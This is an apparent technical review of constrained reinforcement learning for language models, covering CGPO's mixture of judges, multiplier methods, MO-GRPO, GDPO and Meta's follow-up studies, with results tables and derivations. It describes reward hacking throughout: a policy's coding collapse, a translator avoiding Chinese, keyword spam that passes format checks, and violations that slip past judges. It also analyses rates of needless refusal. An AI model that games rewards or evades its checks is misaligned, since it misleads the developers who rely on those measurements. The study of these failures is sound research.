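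A limit on average cost can allow serious violations when the cost is a graded score. If nine responses have a cost of −2 each and a tenth has a cost of 10, the average is −0.8, which satisfies a limit of zero. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) lists later methods that replace the average, including HC-RLHF, which seeks a safety guarantee that holds with high confidence, and RAD, which constrains the whole distribution of costs.

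With a pass-or-fail judge, every failure counts the same, so a very safe response can't offset a very harmful one. But the failures can still be concentrated in one task. If 2% of the prompts ask for bomb instructions, a policy could answer all of them and stay within a 2% limit on failures. A separate limit for each task would prevent this.

### Holding reward models within their useful range

In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) used multipliers to control the reward models themselves. Beyond a certain value, which they call the *proxy point*, more reward goes with worse evaluation results. They trained GPT-2 to write the next line of everyday conversations. One reward measured how similar the wording was to a reference reply, and the other measured whether the two replies had the same intent, such as asking a question.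 They used other measures of text quality and diversity in place of human ratings.

When the researchers trained on either reward alone, the evaluation score rose and then fell. They fitted a surface to the results and found that the best pair of reward values differed from the values at which the score had peaked for each reward alone, because the rewards were correlated.

The most successful version keeps the policy close to its starting model while holding each reward at its proxy point. The multipliers can be negative, so if a reward climbs past its target, training pushes it back down. This version beat a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), run with fixed reward weights. Each method had ten preliminary runs, which PPO used to choose weights and the constrained version used to find proxy points. The constrained version was also more stable when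 training lasted three times as long. Setting the targets 10% too high or too low gave worse results.

The experiments were small and used two simple rewards, and finding the proxy points requires some access to a trusted evaluation. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) implements the method with a reward model based on a language model, but its implementation also needs a "gold" model to locate the point.

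Proxy points and judges address different problems. A policy could keep its average reward exactly at the target and still drop minus signs, an error that a judge would catch. A cap on the average score would still limit the reward model's influence on prompts where every response passes the judges.

### What a filter saves and what it cannot express

Xu and colleagues avoid multipliers because training them alongside the policy takes extensive tuning. Moskovitz and colleagues, for example, had to confine their multipliers to a fixed range to keep the updates stable, and they reduced the optimiser's momentum so that the multipliers didn't stay high after the policy had met a constraint. One of their constrained versions still performed poorly, which they attribute to instability. The work also grows with the number of constraints when each needs its own multiplier, as in *Constrained Group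 Relative Policy Optimization* (2026).

CGPO also has settings to tune, including the KL limit and the number of generations for each task. It plausibly needs less tuning than a multiplier method, but Xu and colleagues have not measured this, since they compare CGPO with PPO and DPO but not with a multiplier method.

A filter is simpler than an adjustable multiplier, but it doesn't let the developer set a limit such as "at most 2% violations". Suppose needless refusals are tolerable on 2% of harmless prompts. Once the rate falls to 1%, a multiplier shrinks and leaves more room for improving helpfulness, while a filter still rejects every needless refusal.

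A filter also can't accept a slight breach in exchange for a large gain. Under a 200-word limit, it rejects both an excellent answer of 203 words and a rambling one of 2,000. With a penalty of $\lambda = 0.01$ per excess word, the first loses 0.03 and the second loses 18, so the excellent answer keeps almost all its reward. The penalty's flexibility is a drawback for dangerous content. If failing the safety judge subtracts 1.5 points, bomb instructions that score 2 points more than a refusal before the penalty would still receive the higher reward.

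A violation limit also needs an accurate judge. If $v$ is the true violation rate, the measured rate is

$$\hat v = v\,(1 - \text{false acceptance rate}) + (1 - v)\,(\text{false rejection rate})$$

The judge in the earlier sample of 200 responses wrongly rejected 10% of good ones, so even a policy with no violations would appear to have a 10% violation rate. Under a 2% limit, the multiplier would keep rising, and the policy could bring it down only by writing whatever the judge happens to accept. The limit is useful only if the false rejection rate is well below it.

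### Putting rewards on a common scale

Some requirements, such as readability, vary by degree and fit more naturally into a weighted sum. Developers often train on such sums with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples a group of responses to each prompt. It computes each response's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward from the response's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. When there are several rewards, developers usually add them up before this normalization.

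*MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) shows that when rewards are added before they are normalised, the reward with the greatest spread dominates the advantage. If the rewards are uncorrelated, the correlation between reward $i$ and the advantage is $\sigma_i / \sigma$, where $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of that reward and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the sum. For two rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5, $\sigma = \sqrt{26} \approx 5.1$, and the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98. MO-GRPO normalises each reward before adding them, which makes both correlations 0.71.

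The researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B to translate English into Chinese, with one reward for accuracy and one for readability. Under GRPO, the model learned to raise its readability score by not writing Chinese. In a second set of runs, a language detection program imposed a large penalty on any output that wasn't Chinese. GPT-4o-mini compared the translations with those of the untrained model, which failed to write Chinese 14.7% of the time.

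| Training method | Language check | Output not in Chinese | Preferred to untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | No | 68.7% | 33.2% |
| MO-GRPO | No | 5.6% | 71.7% |
| GRPO | Yes | 1.2% | 71.5% |
| MO-GRPO | Yes | 0.6% | 74.0% |

The language check is effectively a judge, and adding it to GRPO achieved about the same preference rate as separate normalisation. The advantage of normalisation is that nobody had to foresee this exploit. The check was better at keeping the output in Chinese, and combining the two worked best.

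Ichihara and colleagues acknowledge that giving every reward equal influence can be a problem when one objective matters more, as safety does compared with style. Rewards that oppose each other may also leave the policy almost unchanged. In a test that paired a reward model favouring long answers with a reward for matching a reference length, MO-GRPO moved Qwen's quality score from 5.55 to 5.51 and its length score from 0.42 to 0.44. The researchers consider this the right outcome for conflicting rewards, but it also means training achieved little.

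*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) normalises each reward separately to keep information that GRPO loses. Suppose two responses are scored on two pass-or-fail rewards. If one response earns a total of 0 and the other 1, GRPO gives them advantages of −0.71 and +0.71. It gives the same advantages if the better response earns 2 by meeting both requirements. In that case, GDPO raises the advantages to −1.41 and +1.41, then rescales them across the batch.

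GDPO still loses some distinctions between responses. Liu and colleagues describe a group of three responses, where two meet only one requirement and the third meets only the other, and they expect GDPO to give nonzero advantages. With equal weights, however, the two normalised rewards are exact opposites and cancel out, so in such a group a correct answer in the wrong format gets the same advantage as a wrong answer in the right format.

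In their mathematics experiments, Liu and colleagues gave one reward for correct answers and another for responses of at most 4,000 tokens. They also tried giving the length reward only to correct answers. The table shows results for DeepSeek-R1-7B on AIME problems.

| Training | Accuracy | Responses over the limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO | 53.1% | 0.2% |
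| GRPO, length reward for correct answers only | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, length reward for correct answers only | 57.7% | 12.3% |

GDPO lost less accuracy than GRPO, but only the version with the conditional length reward finished above the untrained model. Changing the weights was much less effective. Lowering the length weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed GRPO's share of overlong responses by less than half a percentage point, and only a weight of 0.25 clearly relaxed the limit.

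The conditional reward gives 0 for a wrong answer, 1 for a long correct answer and 2 for a short correct answer. It therefore requires correctness but gives partial credit when a correct answer is long. A mixture of judges can do the same.

Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *JudgePanel*, add adjustable weights to GDPO. They trained a 14-billion-parameter judge on four rewards and noticed that it mastered the required format after about 50 steps, while the other rewards still had room to improve. Their method compares each reward's average with a target $\rho_k$ and calculates a new weight:

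$$\tilde w_k = w_k\big(1 + \alpha\,(\rho_k - \bar R_k)\big)$$

The factor $\alpha$ is larger when the reward is below its target, so weights rise faster than they fall. The method then moves the old weight part of the way towards the new one. Each weight resembles a Lagrange multiplier, but has minimum and maximum values that keep it from vanishing or dominating the others. Qian and colleagues report that adaptive weights did better than fixed ones. The developer still has to choose the targets, bounds and adjustment speeds, which is the kind of tuning CGPO was meant to avoid.

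### Discarding failures or learning from them

A developer who chooses a filter must also decide whether to ignore the failures, as CRRAFT does, or train against them, as CRPG does. Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, found that RAFT, which trains only on correct responses, was competitive with GRPO and PPO on reasoning tasks. This suggests that discarding failures may sacrifice little performance.

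GRPO's main benefit reportedly comes from dropping prompts where every response is wrong. In such a group, every reward equals the group mean, so every advantage is zero. CRPG uses the mean of the whole batch, so it can still penalise those responses. Skipping those prompts in CRPG would be a simple change to test.

Xiong and colleagues' method, Reinforce-Rej, also drops prompts where every response is correct. Dropping them makes sense when correctness is the only reward, but in CGPO it would discard the reward model's ranking of the correct responses.

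*The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025) argues for learning from failures, and a simple example shows how penalties alone can help. Suppose the policy produces a wrong answer A 40% of the time, correct solutions B and C 30% and 20% of the time, and an unfinished response D 10% of the time. If training halves A's probability and the other responses gain the freed 20 points in proportion to their original probabilities, B rises to 40%, C to 27% and D to 13%. The share of correct solutions rises from 50% to 67%, and the ratio of B to C stays the same. Imitating B alone would tend to crowd out C, which is also correct.

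Penalties depend on the policy already having good alternatives, and here they also made the unfinished response more common. In a real network, the probability removed from penalised responses won't spread so neatly, because similar responses share parameters. The comparison by Zhao and colleagues also gives some support for using failures, though it doesn't isolate their effect.

The judge's false rejections may determine which option to use. Suppose a checker rejects 14% of correct answers, the average that Huang and colleagues measured, and accepts no wrong ones. If the policy is right 30% of the time, 70 wrong responses and about 4 correct ones fail out of every 100, so 6% of the failures are the checker's mistakes. If the policy is right 90% of the time, 10 wrong responses and about 13 correct ones fail, so 56% of the failures are mistakes. Training against failures would then penalise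 more correct answers than wrong ones. A developer could use penalties early on and switch to discarding failures as the pass rate rises, or have a second judge re-examine the failures.

### Matching the treatment to the constraint

The same constraint may need different treatment depending on how reliable its judge is.

| Constraint | Reliability of the judge | Suitable treatment |
|---|---|---|
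| Correct answer or working code | Few errors of either kind | Filter and penalise failures; skip prompts where every response fails |
| Correct answer or working code | Few false acceptances, many false rejections | Filter and discard failures, or re-examine them first |
| No dangerous content | Few false acceptances | Filter, with no trade against reward |
| Needless refusals in at most 2% of responses | False rejection rate well below 2% | Lagrange multiplier with a 2% limit |
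| Length | Exact measurement | Graded reward, given only to responses that pass the essential checks |
| Tone or style | Frequent errors or disagreement | Small weight in a normalised sum |

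## Whether the filter improves the trained model

The main evidence that a mixture of judges improves a model comes from the experiment Xu and colleagues used to introduce CGPO. They fine-tuned the pretrained Llama 3.0 70B to imitate example responses (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT), then trained it for 3,000 steps with DPO. Every run in the main comparison started from the resulting "warm-up" model.

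They trained three CGPO policies from the warm-up model on the five tasks, one with each optimiser, using the same prompts, reward models and judges for all three. For comparison, they trained one policy by continuing DPO to 14,000 steps and another with PPO and no judges. The PPO and CGPO runs each lasted 600 steps with a batch size of 1,024.

### What the results table supports

The figures below are percentages, except engagement, which is an average score. Lower is better in the last two rows. A zero-shot prompt contains only the task, while a four-shot prompt also contains four solved examples.

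| Benchmark | Warm-up | DPO | PPO | CRPG | CRRAFT | CODPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval-2 (chat) | 13.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 25.9 | 43.2 | 18.1 |
| Arena-Hard (harder chat) | 18.8 | 18.3 | 24.3 | 31.2 | 36.8 | 16.8 |
| IFEval (instructions) | 75 | 79 | 81 | 83 | 83 | 70 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 44 | 45 | 46 | 48 | 47 | 46 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 88 | 90 | 91 | 93 | 92 | 90 |
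| HumanEval (coding), zero-shot | 15 | 59 | 0.6 | 76 | 70 | 57 |
| HumanEval, four-shot | 70 | 70 | 66 | 71 | 68 | 67 |
| MBPP (coding), zero-shot | 51 | 49 | 0.2 | 63 | 57 | 51 |
| MBPP, four-shot | 57 | 60 | 62 | 62 | 58 | 55 |
| TruthfulQA (common false beliefs) | 59 | 63 | 65 | 64 | 66 | 63 |
| Engagement | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Safety violations | 3 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
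| False refusals | 16 | 17 | 12 | 4 | 12 | 24 |

CRPG had the highest or joint-highest score on every mathematics and coding test, and CRRAFT did best at chat. Both scored well above PPO on Arena-Hard.

Xu and colleagues' own table contradicts their claim that CRPG and CRRAFT significantly outperform DPO and PPO on all benchmarks. PPO beat CRRAFT on four-shot MBPP and on engagement, and DPO beat it on both four-shot coding tests. CRPG scored a point lower than PPO on TruthfulQA and had more safety violations. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, DPO, PPO and all three CGPO policies scored 75%, one point below the warm-up model.

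PPO scored 7.5 points higher than CODPO on Arena-Hard, and CODPO refused twice as many harmless requests as PPO did. These results contradict the paper's claim that CODPO matches or beats DPO and PPO on every evaluation except IFEval.

The abstract combines results from different models. CRRAFT produced the 12.5-point gain over PPO on Arena-Hard, while CRPG produced the 5-point gain on four-shot HumanEval. CRPG gained 6.9 points on Arena-Hard, and CRRAFT gained 2 on four-shot HumanEval. The abstract also gives a 7.4% gain on AlpacaEval-2, which doesn't match the table. In the table, CRPG gained 1.1 points and CRRAFT gained 18.4, which are relative gains of about 4% and 74%.

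Some of the smaller differences could be due to chance. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so a 5-point lead is about eight problems, and a score near 70% has a margin of error of about ±7 points. The Arena-Hard gains are less likely to be due to chance, because the paper gives error margins of about 2 points for those scores. Neither margin measures how much scores would vary between training runs, and the paper reports no repeat runs.

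A filter doesn't guarantee an improvement. With identical judges, the three optimisers scored between 16.8 and 36.8 on Arena-Hard. PPO's score fell within that range, and CODPO finished below the warm-up model it started from. The choice of optimiser is therefore likely to matter a great deal when using a mixture of judges.

### Why PPO's coding score fell to almost nothing

PPO scored 0.6% on zero-shot HumanEval, or one problem out of 164, down from 15% for the warm-up model. Xu and colleagues attribute the collapse to severe reward hacking.

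With four solved examples in the prompt, however, the PPO model solved 66% of HumanEval and 62% of MBPP, where it tied with CRPG for the best score. These results make it unlikely that the model had forgotten how to program. Without the examples, it probably still wrote reasonable programs but presented them in a way that the testing software couldn't extract or run, and the examples showed it the expected format. This is an inference, because the paper doesn't include the PPO model's failed answers. Extracting the programs from a sample of those answers by hand and running them would show whether it is correct.

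Results from the other models also suggest that the zero-shot score on HumanEval depends heavily on presentation. The SFT model solved 9% of the problems without examples and 62% with them. Continuing DPO from the warm-up model to 14,000 steps raised the zero-shot score from 15% to 59%, while the four-shot score stayed at 70%.

CGPO's coding judge would directly encourage a usable format, because even a good program fails if the judge can't extract it. CRPG raised the zero-shot HumanEval score from 15% to 76%, but the four-shot score only from 70% to 71%. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from delivering code that runs, with little gain in programming skill. The improvement is still useful, since few users include four solved examples with a request.

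### The run without judges

CGPO and PPO differed in their reward models and optimiser settings as well as in their use of judges. For PPO, Xu and colleagues trained one reward model on all their preference data and used it to score every prompt's responses. Mathematics solutions were therefore scored by a model that had partly learned which chat responses users like. CGPO used three reward models and adapted its optimiser settings to each task. Any of these differences could have contributed to CGPO's lead.

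When the CRPG run was repeated with all the judges removed and everything else unchanged, zero-shot coding scores fell markedly after about 180 of the 600 steps, much as they had under PPO. Scores on MATH, GSM8K and the four-shot coding tests still rose, but by considerably less than with the judges.

The strongest evidence in the paper that the judges help comes from the run without them. That run kept the separate reward models, but the model still lost its zero-shot coding ability. PPO's merged reward model therefore can't be the only cause of the collapse, and something the judges supply prevents it.

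The experiment removes all the judges at once and covers only mathematics and coding, so it doesn't show what the judges for safety, factuality, refusals and instruction following contribute. The coding judge seems most likely to prevent the coding collapse, but confirming that would take a run with only that judge removed. Testing each of the five judges described in the text this way would take five more training runs. A smaller model would need less compute, but the results might not carry over to a model with 70 billion parameters.

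The results table gives PPO's scores at the final step, long after its coding performance had begun to decline, even though the researchers tested the policies every 10 steps. A developer watching those tests could have stopped PPO earlier and kept a usable coding model, but would have given up any later gains on other tasks. A fairer table would also include PPO's best checkpoint.

### The trade-off between safety and refusals

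The safety results are less favourable to the filter than the coding results. The table below shows the reported rates as counts per 1,000 test prompts. One set of prompts is meant to provoke dangerous answers, and the other contains harmless requests that sound alarming.

| Policy | Violations per 1,000 adversarial prompts | Refusals per 1,000 harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 30 | 120 |
| CRPG | 50 | 40 |
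| CRRAFT | 20 | 120 |
| CODPO | 10 | 240 |

Among the three CGPO policies, those with fewer refusals had more violations. The judges did not remove the conflict between avoiding refusals and avoiding violations, and the balance differed by optimiser. CRRAFT improved slightly on PPO, with the same rate of refusals and fewer violations, but the paper rounds its rates to the nearest percentage point.

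CRPG's extra violations may have occurred because the false refusal judge can't distinguish justified refusals from needless ones. If dangerous requests ended up in general chat, CRPG would have taught the policy not to refuse them. The paper doesn't test this explanation.

The measurements aren't fully independent of the training either. Xu and colleagues trained a classifier similar to Llama Guard to count violations, and used LlamaGuard2 as the safety judge while training the policy. If both classifiers miss the same kind of violation, the policy could learn to produce it without raising its measured violation rate.

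This problem is more direct for engagement. The researchers trained a predictor on a million user reactions to a chatbot, then used it both to label the reward model's training data and to score the finished policies. The predictor would rank a response that a user liked above one that a user disliked 89% of the time. PPO and CRPG both scored 0.81, which shows that both learned to produce responses this predictor rates highly, but not that people would like their responses equally.

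### Better information or a better filter

Comparing against the run without judges doesn't show why the judges help. They supply information that the reward model doesn't have, and they apply it as a filter. The improvement could come from the added information or from the filtering.

The reward model has none of the stored material, which includes correct answers to about 112,000 mathematics problems, unit tests for about 7,000 programming problems, and answers to the trivia and science questions.

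PPO might also have done much better if it had used the answers. In the earlier arithmetic example, a bonus of more than 1.75 points for a correct answer would have the same effect as a penalty of that size for a wrong one. PPO would then favour both correct solutions without a filter.

The most useful experiment would compare two runs with the same judges, reward models and optimiser. In one, a failed check excludes a response from the positive group, as in CGPO. In the other, the verdict adds a bonus to the reward, and the developer tunes its size, because a bonus that is too small would make the filter look better than it is. If the two runs do equally well, the benefit comes from the information in the judges' verdicts. If the filter does better, refusing to trade correctness against other qualities also helps.

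A second experiment could keep the filter but withhold the answers and unit tests. A language model would judge each solution from the problem alone, much as a reward model must. Any improvement over the run without judges would be hard to attribute to stored answers, although the judge model's knowledge would still contribute.

The existing results provide one partial test of filtering. The instruction-following judge has little information that the reward model lacks, because the format rule it checks usually also appears in the prompt, where the reward model could in principle use it. On IFEval, CRPG and CRRAFT scored 83% and PPO scored 81%. With 541 prompts, the margin of error on each score is about 3 points, so this is weak evidence for filtering. CODPO used the same judge and scored 70%, five points below the warm-up model.

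The gain is clearer in mathematics. PPO raised the MATH score from 44% to 46% without stored answers, and CRPG raised it to 48% with them. On GSM8K, PPO achieved three of CRPG's five points of improvement. Even if the judges are responsible for the rest of the gain, these scores can't show whether it came from the filter or the stored answers.

### Where training starts

Xu and colleagues also tested whether the warm-up stage was worthwhile. They ran CRPG with its judges from three starting points: the SFT model, the warm-up model with 3,000 steps of DPO, and the DPO baseline with 14,000 steps.

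Starting from the warm-up model gave better results than starting from the SFT model on every benchmark except GSM8K. The researchers expected this because DPO trains directly on the human comparisons, while reinforcement learning uses them only through the reward models.

Starting from a policy with more DPO training did not lead to better final scores. The run from the DPO baseline began with the highest scores but did not finish ahead of the others. Late in training, it declined markedly on helpfulness, the ARC science questions, MATH and four-shot coding. Xu and colleagues suggest that a heavily optimised DPO policy explores too little to keep improving.

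If they are right, the judges may also have distinguished less between responses, because near-identical responses to a prompt tend to get the same verdict. Accuracy on MATH fell even though the mathematics judge was active throughout, so checking every answer during training does not by itself prevent a decline on new problems.

The helpfulness result is less certain than the others. Running AlpacaEval-2 and Arena-Hard throughout training would have been expensive, so the researchers trained another reward model on rankings by a language model and tracked its average score. They acknowledge that this reward model may have overfitted the prompts, since they used the same prompts to train it and to test the policies. They also tried only 3,000 steps of DPO warm-up between none and the full 14,000, so 3,000 may not be the best choice.

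### Reusing the filter for self-correction

Two later Meta projects built on CGPO, which shows that the method can be adapted. Both share authors with the original paper, so neither is an independent test of the method.

Zhao and colleagues used the filter in SPOC, their method for training a model to check its own mathematics and try again within the same response if it finds an error. The main version trains with RAFT, and a program compares final answers with the known ones. The filter drops problems for which no response contains a correct solution or a correct check. Otherwise, the policy could imitate a wrong answer because all the alternatives were wrong too.

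Training lasted 256 steps with a batch size of 2,048. The table shows accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from MATH.

| Starting model | Before training | Plain RAFT | SPOC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52.2% | 55.2% | 61.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 65.8% | 74.2% | 77.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75.6% | 76.6% | 77.8% |

SPOC improved all three models, but the comparison with plain RAFT doesn't isolate the filter's effect. SPOC's lead also reflects the self-checking and an extra round of fine-tuning that taught the model to do it, and the results table has no version of SPOC without the filter. The runs also rewarded correctness directly, so there was no flawed preference model for the filter to compensate for. The results therefore provide little evidence about whether judges prevent reward hacking.

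Self-correction contributed less than the totals suggest. The trained Llama 3.1 70B model was right 77.0% of the time on its first attempt and 77.4% after a second. Its checks were too lenient to help much, since it approved 100 of its 115 wrong first solutions along with all 385 correct ones. The checks were therefore right 80% of the time, barely better than the 77% it would have got by approving everything.

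The 8B model was stricter, approving 70 of 205 wrong solutions and rejecting 29 of 295 correct ones. A second attempt raised its accuracy from 59% to 61%. Training with a reliable external checking program did not teach either model to check its own solutions reliably, so a developer couldn't replace the program with these models' self-checks.

### Adding a budget to the filter

Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Think Smarter not Harder*, adapted CGPO to control how much computation a model spends on each problem. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to answer mathematics problems either by writing a single solution or by making up to eight attempts within one response and stopping once the same answer had appeared three times. The second option is more accurate but uses more computation.

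The researchers kept CGPO's requirements that a response be correct and stay close to the reference policy, but dropped the reward model. They then capped the proportion of long responses among those the policy imitates. For each batch, an optimisation program chooses which correct responses to use, reserving the long ones for problems where extra attempts raise accuracy most.

The paper illustrates how the new method differs from plain CGPO with two problems, four responses to each, and a 50% cap on the share of long responses chosen. All four responses to the easy problem are correct. For the hard problem, both long responses are correct but only one of the two short ones is. Plain CGPO has no reward model here to rank the correct responses, so it chooses among them at random. It might choose a long response for both problems, which exceeds the cap, or a short one for the hard problem.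 The new method chooses a short response for the easy problem and a long one for the hard problem.

This is a worked example, not an experiment. The paper's main results table compares the new method with fine-tuned versions of the same model, again on MATH-500. It has no row for plain CGPO, so it doesn't measure how much the budget adds.

| Model | Accuracy | Average attempts per response |
|---|---|---|
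| Fine-tuned to make several attempts every time | 56.8% | 5.67 |
| Fine-tuned to choose when to make several attempts | 55.6% | 5.74 |
| Trained with a 25% cap | 54.2% | 2.24 |
| Trained with a 50% cap | 55.4% | 2.16 |
| Trained with a 75% cap | 57.0% | 4.32 |

The models with caps all started from the second model in the table. With a 50% cap, accuracy barely changed, but the average number of attempts fell by more than 60%. Yu and colleagues found that the models used long responses mostly on harder problems. Under the 25% cap, the model used long responses on only 2% of the easiest problems.

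The optimisation program lets a pass-or-fail filter enforce a limit on a proportion of responses without a Lagrange multiplier. A similar limit might work for needless refusals, but Yu and colleagues tested only response length.

The limits held almost exactly on the training problems but less reliably on new ones. By the end of training, the policy with the 75% cap was making several attempts at nearly every test problem and had lost its efficiency advantage. The figures in the table come from each run's best checkpoint, so they don't reflect this decline. Yu and colleagues attribute the decline to differences between the training and test problems, and suggest that training on more than their roughly 10,000 prompts might help.

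## How judge coverage limits what the model learns

A mixture of judges checks only for problems its developer anticipated. *Judge coverage* is the share of possible failures in a response that at least one of the judges run on that prompt would catch. A failure that no judge catches passes the filter, and the reward model's score for the response then largely determines whether training makes that failure more common.

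### The best policy the filter allows

A hard filter adds one condition to the problem of maximising reward minus $\beta$ times KL divergence. The policy must never produce a response outside the judged-feasible region, written here as $\hat F$. The best policy is then

$$\pi^*(a \mid s) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{1}{Z(s)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\, e^{r(s,a)/\beta} & \text{if } (s,a) \in \hat F \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

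where $Z(s)$ is the sum of $\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\,e^{r(s,a)/\beta}$ over the passing responses, which makes the probabilities add up to 1.

To check this, take logarithms of the first line. For a passing response, $r(s,a) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)} + \beta \log Z(s)$. Substituting this into the objective gives, for any policy $\pi$ that produces only passing responses,

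$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r(s,a)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \beta \log Z(s) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term on the right is the same for every policy. KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when two distributions are equal, so the maximum is at $\pi = \pi^*$.

Xu and colleagues cap the KL divergence instead of subtracting a penalty. When the cap limits the policy, the solution has the same form as with a penalty, and the tightness of the cap determines $\beta$. A cap can be too tight for any policy to produce only passing responses. If a share $p$ of the reference policy's responses to a prompt pass, a policy that produces only passing responses must have a KL divergence of at least $-\ln p$ from the reference on that prompt. This minimum is 0.21 when 81% pass and 6.9 when one in a thousand passes.

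The formula contains the judges' verdicts but not the true constraints, so it treats a violation that passes the judges the same as a good response. Among passing responses, it multiplies the ratio of two responses' probabilities by $e^{\Delta/\beta}$, where $\Delta$ is the difference between their reward model scores, just as it would without judges. The reward model's errors therefore still have their full effect among these responses.

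Suppose 80% of the reference policy's responses to a prompt are good, 19% are violations that the judge catches, and 1% are violations that it misses. The good responses all have the same score, and the missed violations score $\Delta$ higher.

| Score gap $\Delta$ | Good responses after training | Missed violations after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.8% | 1.2% |
| $2\beta$ | 91.5% | 8.5% |
| $5\beta$ | 35% | 65% |

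In the last row, $e^5$ is about 148, so the missed violations have a weight of 148 against 80 for the good responses, or 65% of the total. The judge passes all of these responses, so it reports no violations. The reward model doesn't have to be badly wrong to cause this. With $\beta = 0.1$, a gap of $5\beta$ is half a point, which is only a 62% preference for the violation under the Bradley-Terry formula.

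The filter can also shift the policy from one kind of violation to another. Suppose the violations that the judge catches also score $5\beta$ higher than good responses. Without the judge, 97% of the optimal policy's responses would be violations, and 5% of all responses would be violations of the kind the judge misses. With the judge, total violations would fall by a third, to 65% of responses, but all of them would be of the kind it misses, making that kind 13 times as common.

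If the judge missed violations in 0.1% of responses instead of 1%, missed violations would fall from 65% to 16% of the final policy's responses at a gap of $5\beta$. But another $2.3\beta$ of error in the reward model would bring the share back to 65%, because $e^{2.3}$ is about 10, which cancels the tenfold reduction in misses.

These figures describe the optimum, and real training stops short of it. Some optimisers can nevertheless spread a missed violation quickly when the score gap is tiny. CRRAFT trains the policy to imitate the highest-scoring response that passes the judges, so the ranking matters but the size of the gap doesn't. Suppose missed violations make up 1% of the policy's output and always outscore good responses. With four samples per prompt, at least one missed violation appears on 3.9% of prompts, and CRRAFT selects it. If the policy copied the selected responses perfectly,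 the share of missed violations in its output would rise from 1% to 3.9%, 15%, 47% and 92% over four rounds. Actual updates are much smaller, and CRRAFT's drift limit discards responses that have become too likely.

### Four gaps in coverage

The simplest gap in coverage is a requirement that no judge checks. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) trained models with rewards for following format rules that a program can check. One of their prompts asks how far a flower shop should cut its prices to maximize profit. Its format rules include a minimum of 972 words, at least five uses of the word "interview", and six highlighted sections. The heavily trained model responded with a long string of highlighted keywords, repeated over and over, and did not attempt the flower shop problem. The keyword checks may have worked perfectly, but no check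 tested whether the response answered the question.

A judge may also run on only some of the prompts that need it. CGPO's factuality judge needs a stored answer, so it ran only on questions from TriviaQA and ARC. It did not run on the general chat task's other prompts, which came from UltraChat and LMSys-55k (about 208,000 and 50,000 examples, according to the paper). If a user in one of those conversations asks when the first Peanuts cartoon appeared, the policy can invent a date without failing any judge.

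Training on the trivia questions might still make the policy more truthful elsewhere, but the CGPO results show little evidence of this. On the ARC benchmark, which resembles the prompts the judge covered, CRPG scored 92%, while PPO, CRRAFT and CODPO all scored 90%. On TruthfulQA, no CGPO policy beat PPO, which was trained without judges, by more than a point. The comparison is rough because PPO also used a different reward model.

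A judge can also miss errors within the constraint it checks. CGPO's mathematics judge checks only the final answer, and about 87% of the mathematics prompts come from AQuA, a dataset of multiple-choice questions with five options. If the prompts keep those options, a policy that guesses will pass a fifth of the time. With four guesses, there is a 59% chance that at least one passes, and training may then reinforce the reasoning that came before it, even if that reasoning is wrong.

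The last gap is in the kinds of prompt used for training. CGPO's synthetic instructions contain at most three types of format rule. *MulDimIF* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 models on instructions of increasing difficulty, and average accuracy fell from 81% with one category of constraint to 37% with four. A policy that does well on three rules may therefore do much worse on a longer list, and CGPO's judges would never evaluate it on one during training.

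A narrower range of values can have a similar effect. Pyatkin and colleagues trained one model on values outside the test's range, such as limits of 20 to 40 sentences when the test used 1 to 20. It consistently did worse than a model trained on the test's range. Training on a wider range that included the test values worked about as well as training on the test's range, and often better.

If no judge checks a constraint, the developer has to add one, or change an existing judge if it misses some violations. Neither fix would help with the UltraChat conversations unless the developer also found reference material that lets the factuality judge run on them. If prompts are missing, the developer has to write or collect them.

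### Meta's experiment with "love" reactions

A later Meta project shows what can happen when a reward has an obvious flaw and no judge covers it. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* describes training a chatbot to earn more "love" reactions, heart emojis that users attached to about 0.1% of messages. The researchers chose this signal partly because people who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to still be using the chatbot a week or two later.

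A reward model trained on a million conversations predicted whether a response would receive a heart. Across ten earlier chatbot versions, its average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in real reactions. But none of those versions had been trained on this reward, so the correlation couldn't show how a policy would behave once training gave it an incentive to exploit the reward.

The paper calls its method a variant of the mixture of judges, but the method combines three reward models, for helpfulness, safety and love. The paper describes no pass-or-fail judges, so its experiment is evidence about rewards without a filter.

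All three versions of the chatbot started from a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and used weights of 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety. They differed only in the weight on love. The researchers randomly assigned real users to one of the three versions, and each version received at least a million prompts.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on love | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
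| Change in love reactions | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| False refusals | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
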